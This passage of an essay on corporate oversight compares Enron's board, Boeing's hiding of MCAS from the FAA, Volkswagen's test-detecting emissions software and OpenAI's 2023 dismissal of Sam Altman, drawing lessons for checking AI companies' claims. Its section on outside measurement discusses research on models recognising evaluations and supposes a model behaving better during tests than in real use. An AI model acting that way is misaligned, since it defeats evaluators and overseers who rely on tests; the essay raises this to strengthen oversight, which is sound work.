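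Directors need to talk to people below the top executives. Enron's directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers, and the board did not regularly meet without management. Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, told Powers and colleagues that he had complained to Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, in March 2000. McMahon said that his boss, Fastow, was pressuring him to accept deals that were bad for Enron. Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. Neither man told the board, and McMahon soon moved to another job at the company.

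McMahon, who knew about the problem, regularly gave presentations to the finance committee, but the directors apparently never asked him about it in private. At an AI company, directors could meet with the people who ran a model's safety tests, without those employees' managers present. These meetings should be routine, since a tester whom the board calls in only during a dispute would be easy to identify as the source of a complaint.

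A committee also needs advisers who haven't worked on the matter and are free to examine all of it. Powers and colleagues found the most serious problems in the Raptors only after studying the transactions in detail and consulting their own accountants. Vinson & Elkins had agreed not to do either. An AI company's board would need someone who can read test logs and judge whether the tests were adequate, and its usual law firm and financial auditor are unlikely to have that expertise. If the chief executive chooses the adviser or decides which records to provide, the directors could get another confident report that misses the main problem.

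Enron's directors gave themselves very little time. They approved the first of Fastow's partnerships three days after management faxed them the proposal, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a share split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. In a single afternoon, they could have read several approval forms and called the people who had signed them. Spending more time on longer presentations wouldn't have helped.

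Directors also have to insist on an answer. In October 2000, the finance committee asked the compensation committee to find out how much Fastow was earning from the partnerships. Charles LeMaistre, the compensation committee's chairman, twice asked an Enron official for the outside income of all the top officers, without naming Fastow, to avoid starting gossip. The official didn't provide it, and LeMaistre let the matter drop.

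A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the partnerships' profits, LeMaistre and another director called Fastow and asked how much he had made from them. Fastow said the partnerships had paid him $45 million, and the board put him on leave the next day. But according to LeMaistre, Fastow also said that only one other Enron employee had benefited from the partnerships, which the board later learned was untrue. The directors had learned the most important number by asking directly, but they still needed records to check the rest of what Fastow said. Powers and colleagues thought the directors could have asked for Fastow's tax return from the partnerships.

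Enron's board could remove Fastow quickly once it decided to act. A board may find it much harder to remove a chief executive who has strong support from employees and investors, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

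## Boeing and Volkswagen: how regulators were misled and how it came out

Enron misled people about its accounts, while Boeing and Volkswagen misled regulators about how their products behaved. An AI company's false claim about a model's safety would be more like what Boeing and Volkswagen did. Boeing's deception came out after two crashes killed 346 people, and Volkswagen's because university researchers measured its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

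### What the 737 MAX software did

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient plane. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their size and position changed how the plane handled. During a sharp, corkscrew-like turn at high speed, its nose tended to pitch up. Airline pilots don't normally fly such turns, but the MAX had to handle them acceptably to meet federal airworthiness standards.

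Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. According to the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* that Boeing signed with the Department of Justice in January 2021, MCAS could at first activate only in high-speed turns, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Later in development, Boeing lowered the minimum speed to about 20%, so MCAS could also activate at the speeds planes fly just after takeoff.

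MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

### What Boeing admitted hiding

Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with different managers, reviewed the new plane. One decided whether it was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need.

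Boeing wanted the second group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" would have required sessions in a full flight simulator. Boeing estimated that avoiding simulator training saved it $243.6 million.

Boeing accepted the following account as true when it signed the agreement:

- **June 2015:** Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns.
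- **Later:** Boeing widened the range of speeds. It told the airworthiness group but not the training group.
- **August 2016:** The training group provisionally chose Level B.
- **15 November 2016:** A Boeing technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator, and told a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them.
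- **November 2016 and January 2017:** The pilot asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report because it operated outside normal flying conditions.
- **July 2017:** The group published the report, which required Level B training and didn't mention MCAS. Airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

On this account, the pilot's description of MCAS began as an honest mistake and became a misleading omission once he learned about the change. Because he didn't have to say anything new, an FAA official listening for a change in tone might have heard none. An FAA employee did ask him about the simulator session soon afterwards, and according to the agreement, he kept quiet about what he had seen.

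The two pilots weren't parties to the agreement, which doesn't name them. Prosecutors later charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, with deceiving the same FAA group. A jury acquitted him of all charges in March 2022, according to the updated version of the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (Koenig, 2022) reports that the jury took less than two hours, and that Forkner's lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing and FAA officials were trying to avoid blame. Boeing's admissions bind the company but don't establish that Forkner committed a crime.

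Investigators also disagreed about management's role. The Justice Department concluded that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blamed a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, faulty engineering assumptions, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

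Both conclusions could be right. Managers had made Level B a goal for the plane, and the pilot wrote in 2014 that he would get the blame if Boeing lost it. Employees under that kind of pressure may hide a problem without anyone telling them to. If a director had asked the chief executive whether anyone had ordered staff to mislead the FAA, the chief executive could perhaps have honestly said no.

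The SEC brought a separate case against Boeing and its chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, over what Boeing told the public. A month after the first crash, Boeing issued a statement that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that Boeing had by then identified MCAS as a safety issue and started to redesign it. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

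### Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new plane, so it lets manufacturers do some of the checking. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, certain Boeing employees reviewed designs and test results and could approve them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing still paid these employees, who numbered about 1,500, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

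The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the arrangement failed to ensure the Boeing employees were independent enough, and that FAA engineers had trouble balancing oversight with their own certification work.

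Regulators have good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know the plane best, and the inspector general described the FAA's historical safety record as excellent. But an employee who finds a problem has to report it against the interests of the company that decides their pay and promotion. The regulator also learns less than it would by doing the work itself, which makes it harder to notice when an explanation doesn't make sense.

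Delegation doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because Boeing had told the FAA's airworthiness group that MCAS could operate at lower speeds. One email from that group to the training group could have corrected the mistake. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The inspector general's web page lists two as still open, including one that would require the training group to formally document its approvals and test flights.

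In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move a plane's flight controls without the pilot's direct input. It also gave the FAA more say over which company employees may act on its behalf. The disclosure rule should help the FAA learn about another system like MCAS, but a manufacturer could still hide a danger that the law doesn't list.

### What Boeing's board wasn't hearing

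Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee the safety of its planes. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the main claim to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. At that early stage Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true, but the shareholders had based many of them on internal records they obtained from Boeing.

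Zurn wrote that no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The board didn't regularly set aside time to discuss safety, and no procedure required management to report on it. Directors received safety information only when management chose to provide it. Employees' safety complaints reached managers but not the board.

Enron's directors had at least required an annual review of their finance chief's deals. On the facts Zurn assumed, Boeing's directors hadn't asked for any regular report on the safety of the company's main product, so executives didn't have to lie to keep them uninformed.

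The two sides settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. By then, Boeing had created a permanent board committee on aerospace safety.

### How the criminal case ended

Under the 2021 agreement, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but promised to drop the charge if the company met the agreement's terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate airlines. It also promised to improve how it prevented and detected fraud.

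In May 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken that promise, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal that December. In May 2025, the two sides signed a new agreement under which prosecutors would drop the case. The judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant.

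Some victims' families challenged both agreements and lost. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released the government from that agreement. The court also ruled it had no power to decide whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer objected that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May 2026, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

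Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that payments from a new $444.5 million fund for the victims' families were about to begin in September. Each victim's estate is due an equal share of about $1.28 million.

Boeing never stood trial, and Forkner was the only person criminally tried over the deception, so no court has heard full evidence about what Boeing's senior executives knew.

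### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

In an official American emissions test, a car runs in a laboratory with its driven wheels on rollers. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The pattern is public so that every manufacturer's cars face the same test, but publishing it also made it possible to write software that could recognise the test.

In September 2015, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation describing how Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests. It monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test the wheels turn but the driver hardly steers, which rarely happens for long on a road. When the measurements matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. At other times it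 made them less effective, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems.

The EPA had a real measurement for each type of car, while the FAA's training group had none for MCAS. But the EPA's measurement showed only how the cars behaved during the test.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid for the tests that exposed Volkswagen's cars, but it wasn't trying to catch the company. Diesel cars in Europe polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory. The group expected diesel cars sold in the United States to do better because they had to meet stricter limits, and it hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

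It hired researchers at West Virginia University, who fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment that analysed the exhaust as they drove. The researchers used five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and hills. In their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, they compared the results with the legal limit for nitrogen oxides:

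| Car | Emissions on the road |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route |

They also drove the Passat about 2,500 miles from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions were still well above the limit. Yet both Volkswagens met the limit when tested in a California laboratory.

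The laboratory result ruled out the simplest explanation, that the two cars had broken pollution controls. The BMW's result made it harder to blame the portable equipment or the routes. Three cars were far too few to estimate the average emissions of American diesels, but an excess of up to 35 times was too large to dismiss as ordinary variation. The results didn't show why the two cars polluted more on the road, and the report contained no accusation of cheating.

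### Sixteen months of explanations

The researchers published their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. In between, according to the EPA's notice, the company blamed the high emissions on various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it announced a recall and presented a software update as a solution.

The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, tested the updated cars and found only a limited improvement. It then varied its tests to find the cause, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fit the results.

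The regulators could also make Volkswagen answer, because a manufacturer needs their approval to sell each year's new models. They made clear that they wouldn't approve the company's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. According to the facts Volkswagen later accepted in its American plea agreement, an employee told California officials about the software in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions. On 3 September, the company formally admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", the legal term for equipment or software that weakens pollution controls outside a test.

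Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, had resigned within days of the EPA's notice, saying he wasn't aware of any wrongdoing on his part. He later denied criminal charges brought by German prosecutors. The road tests had shown that the company's claim about its cars was false, but they couldn't show which executives knew.

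### Why one deception took crashes to expose

Regulators disproved Volkswagen's story by repeatedly comparing it with measurements of the cars. The FAA's training group relied on Boeing's description of MCAS and learned the truth only after the first crash. Neither case depended on anyone judging whether an executive looked or sounded honest.

A simulator session could have exposed the mistake about MCAS before any passengers flew on the MAX, since that was how Boeing's pilot discovered it. But an FAA pilot would have needed access to an up-to-date simulator and a reason to try the right conditions at low speed, and Boeing's description of MCAS gave the training group no such reason.

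Independent testing was also more likely to work on Volkswagen's cars than on the 737 MAX. The cars polluted too much on almost any ordinary drive, so the researchers could find the problem without knowing what to look for. The danger from MCAS appeared when a sensor failed. Airlines flew the 737 MAX for 17 months before the first fatal crash, so an outside team could have flown it on normal routes for months and found nothing wrong.

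Outsiders could also rent or borrow a Volkswagen. They couldn't do that with an airliner still in development, and they can't do it with an unreleased AI model.

### What outsiders can measure about AI

Claims about what a released AI model can do are the most like Volkswagen's. If a company reports that its model solves 80% of a set of programming problems, an independent evaluator can run the model on similar problems and compare the scores. Neither has to trust the other's account of the result, as long as they agree on the model version, the settings and how to score the answers.

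A comparison of this kind caught a discrepancy in April 2025. Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking, second place, as Meta's announcement disclosed in less prominent text. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta said it experiments with many custom versions.

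AI models may also be able to recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model's AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one, but evaluators have reason to check, as researchers did when they tested Volkswagens outside the laboratory.

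Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software deliberately. An AI model might learn to behave better during tests without anyone at the company intending it. An executive who then told a regulator that the model had passed every safety test would be sincere, and the records would support the statement. Only a test that the model couldn't distinguish from ordinary use would be likely to expose the problem. (Audits can also be designed to withstand deception by the company.)

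Outside testing is much less useful for checking claims about what happens inside a company. An evaluator can't tell from a released model whether the company monitors its employees' use of a more capable one, or whether staff removed a failed test from a safety review. Checking these claims requires access to the company's records and staff. A regulator that gets this information from the company's own staff has much the same problem the FAA had with Boeing.

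The chance of a future catastrophe is the hardest claim to measure. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and the model never does anything dangerous. A common statistical rule gives an approximate upper limit for the true failure rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

So the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, that would mean 3,000 daily failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million realistic tests without a failure. Even then, the tests might not include the rare combination of circumstances that leads to a catastrophe.

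Aviation regulators can at least estimate risk from decades of records on crashes and failed parts. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes. When an executive tells a regulator that the risk is low, outsiders can repeat some of the tests behind the claim, but they have to judge whether those tests justify the conclusion.

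## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Unlike Boeing's directors, who never asked for regular reports on safety, OpenAI's directors did ask questions, and some came to believe that their chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't answering candidly. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Fortune, 2023). Within five days he had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

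OpenAI's business was controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Of the six directors in November 2023, three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, made up the majority that dismissed Altman.

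For almost two years, the public knew about the dismissal mainly from interviews and press reports. Then many of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sworn testimony deserves more weight, because lying can be a crime and the other side's lawyers can challenge the witness. But witnesses can still misremember or hold grudges, and many of these witnesses had something at stake. Musk owned a competing AI company. Sutskever had founded one too, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

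### What made the directors suspicious

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board in advance, and that directors found out on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and hadn't expected it to become so popular, which might explain why nobody thought to tell the directors.

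Toner also said in the interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey described an example in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. By Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the deployment safety board, a panel that reviewed models before release, had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

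Hagey reported that at about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors heard about it afterward from an employee in a hallway. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the release in India was one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

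In 2023 the directors also learned that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. Toner said he hadn't told them, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. The board confronted him about the fund, according to a press report discussed in *An OA update*, an online forum thread. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had temporarily put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, and that he had no financial interest in it. He gave up ownership that year.

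The former directors testified under oath that problems had accumulated. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest.

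The directors learned most of this by luck. If Hagey's account is right, they found out about India after that meeting only because of the route one of them took out of the building.

### Sutskever's 52-page memo

According to press reports from 2023, Sutskever approached some of the other directors that October and gave them about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. In a deposition in the Musk case on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

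Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to the three outside directors in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the directors' discussions.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he had believed what she told him and that it hadn't occurred to him to check it with the other people involved. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman.

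A claim that had passed through three people before it reached the directors needed checking. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain employees, but he didn't know whether they ever did. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand information should lead to further investigation.

A long memo can also look like more evidence than it is. Suppose a director gives each of 20 allegations an even chance of being wrong. If they come from 20 unconnected sources, the chance that all of them are wrong is about one in a million. But if they all come through one colleague, and there is a 10% chance that this colleague has misunderstood the whole situation, the chance that all 20 are wrong is at least 10%. Screenshots reduce this problem because a director can check that they are genuine, but somebody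 still chose which conversations to capture and where to cut them off.

Sutskever also had his own motives. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters. One of his complaints was that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. These motives gave the directors a reason to check what Sutskever told them, but people with grievances are often the ones who notice problems. The America West mechanics who complained to the FAA were also in a dispute with their employer.

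### When people compared notes

In a video deposition played for the jury, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and his account differed from Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, Futurism's *Under Oath* reports.

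If two accounts conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show why. Altman might have misunderstood something a lawyer told him, or Kwon might have changed his mind. The directors could have looked for messages between Altman and the legal department, or asked Kwon directly.

Another conflict concerned Toner's place on the board. In October 2023, she published a paper that some people at OpenAI read as criticising the company and praising its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. In March 2024, Altman apologised for how he had handled a disagreement with a former director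 he believed was harming OpenAI. He said he should have shown more grace and care, but did not say he had lied.

Murati's general complaint was that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she also testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify dismissing him. Executives can believe that their boss misleads them and still think the company needs him. The directors may have mistaken her evidence for a promise to support his dismissal.

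Press reports of sworn testimony can conflict. Khaleej Times reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos" among executives, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said this about Musk.

### Five days in November

The directors' public statement contained no examples of what Altman had failed to tell them. They made Murati interim chief executive, and she asked for a fuller explanation. According to Hagey, the directors felt they couldn't reveal how much of their evidence had come from her. So employees had to decide whom to believe without seeing the memo, and they knew Altman much better than they knew the outside directors.

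Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman (Fortune, 2024). More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares.

Sutskever also signed the letter, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. In his deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner replying that this would be consistent with its mission.

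The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the company running without him. Research on audit committees suggests that expert directors achieve less when the chief executive is powerful. By 21 November the board had agreed to bring him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers.

The directors could have put Altman on leave while outside lawyers investigated, as Enron's board did with its finance chief. That might have given employees a process they could trust and Altman a chance to reply. But an investigation takes weeks, which Altman could have used to rally support. Because the directors acted in secret, he could not organise against them, but they also could not find out beforehand how staff and investors would react.

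### Altman's explanation

At trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman about the board's statement on candour. Altman replied, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He said he had accepted the decision at first and was so upset that he almost didn't return. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie.

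He has some grounds for doubt. The dispute over Toner's paper was recent, and Sutskever had his own complaints about how Altman managed the company. Many people assumed at the time that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work, but Toner denied this in a statement quoted in Fortune (2023).

The invitation to return is weaker evidence. Directors who no longer believed Altman's account might still have asked him back because they had just learned that the company could collapse. A board can also have several reasons for dismissing someone. Toner might have been annoyed about her treatment and also right that Altman wasn't telling the directors enough.

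### The WilmerHale review

The new board set up a committee of Taylor and Summers to oversee an outside review, and OpenAI (2023) announced that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and current executives. They looked into the concerns the old board had heard and into other issues they found themselves. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024:

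- The dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman.
- The board's public statement had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors were not acting on worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
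- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor said the review also concluded that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). OpenAI did not publish the full report.

The summary omits whether Altman had told the directors the truth about particular matters, which is what an outsider would most want to know. WilmerHale's second finding means the directors gave their real reasons, but those reasons might still have been mistaken. Its last finding means the board was free to keep Altman, but this doesn't clear him, because a board is also free to keep an executive who has misled it.

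The third finding and what former directors have said about safety reviews could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A director may think a model is safe and still lose trust in an executive who misdescribes how the company tested it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at trial. Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer said a board couldn't accept that even if the model turned out to be safe.

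Taylor and Summers publicly rejected Toner and McCauley's account in May 2024. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming over six months of nearly daily contact with the company. Their view carries some weight because they had read the review's findings and had good reason to be alert. But they were describing a later period, when Altman knew that people were watching him closely. Directors who feel well informed may also be unaware that information is missing.

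Enron's board published the report it had commissioned, so anyone could compare the directors' excuses with the evidence. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to do the same, such as protecting employees who had spoken in confidence, but it could have released a version without names, or at least WilmerHale's conclusion on each allegation.

The new board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline, so that all employees and contractors can report concerns without having to approach a director in person.

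### Agreements that kept former employees quiet

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. Former employees are a valuable source for a board because they know what happened and no longer have a job to lose. Whistleblower protection laws may not help someone who has already signed such an agreement.

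Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to take back shares. OpenAI removed the provision and released former employees from the agreements.

A signature is good evidence that an executive had the chance to learn about a provision, but it doesn't prove that he read the relevant page. Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. An investigator trying to find out what Altman knew would look for emails in which someone explained the provision to him or asked him to approve its use.

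Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for Anthropic, was harsher in a 2025 court declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the agreements and about his involvement in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying to them about other important subjects too, which goes well beyond the evidence about the agreements. Altman has continued to describe himself as honest.

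### "No equity in OpenAI"

Musk's lawyers also challenged Altman's May 2023 statement to a Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Later that year, OpenAI stated on its website that he held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment in the company.

Whether Altman's Senate answer was misleading depends partly on how a listener would understand "equity". Many people would use the word only for shares someone owns directly, but a senator who wanted to know whether Altman could profit from OpenAI's success might have considered even a small indirect stake relevant. As Molo went through people and government bodies he believed Altman had lied to, the judge reminded jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", the Daily Journal reported.

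Altman's other investments may matter more than the fund. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers pointed out that OpenAI did business with several companies in which Altman had a financial stake, including the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. An executive can truthfully say he has no equity in his own company while benefiting from its contracts. A director could avoid this problem by asking him for a written list of all his direct and indirect interests in OpenAI and in any company it deals with.

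### What the jury decided

Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into what he called a moneymaking business. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, which they denied. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that he had filed the suit too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

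Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years. Musk filed the case in August 2024, so the main question for jurors was what he had known by August 2021. According to The Decoder (2026), they answered only the questions about the time limit on the verdict form. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, or rule on OpenAI's argument, described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that Musk had himself acted improperly.

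The jury therefore did not rule on Altman's candour. The events that had worried the directors, such as the ChatGPT launch, took place after August 2021 and had little to do with when Musk should have sued. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had not ruled on that either. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

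### Where the warning signs came from

The table shows how the main doubts about Altman's statements arose and which records might resolve them. Altman or OpenAI has disputed or explained most of these matters, as described above.

| Matter | How the doubt arose | Strongest public evidence | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | Directors found out after the release | Sworn testimony from Zilis | Board emails and minutes from 2022 |
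| Approval of GPT-4 additions | Toner asked for proof | Press report by Hagey | The safety panel's decisions |
| Ownership of the startup fund | Directors learned of it from someone other than Altman | Interview with Toner | Ownership filings and Altman's disclosures to the board |
| Legal clearance to skip a safety review | Murati asked Kwon | Sworn testimony from Murati | Altman's messages with the legal department |
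| McCauley's view of Toner | Directors compared accounts | Sworn testimony from McCauley | Messages or notes from the conversations |
| Agreements with departing staff | Former employees and journalists examined the contracts | Documents with Altman's signature | Emails explaining the provision to him |

None of these doubts arose because Altman looked nervous or sounded evasive. That fits the experiments on lie detection, in which a speaker's manner was a poor guide to whether they were lying. It also fits the accusation against him. Molo asked Altman whether he told people what he thought they wanted to hear, true or not. An executive who did that would reassure each listener, and nobody would notice a problem until two of them compared what they had been told.

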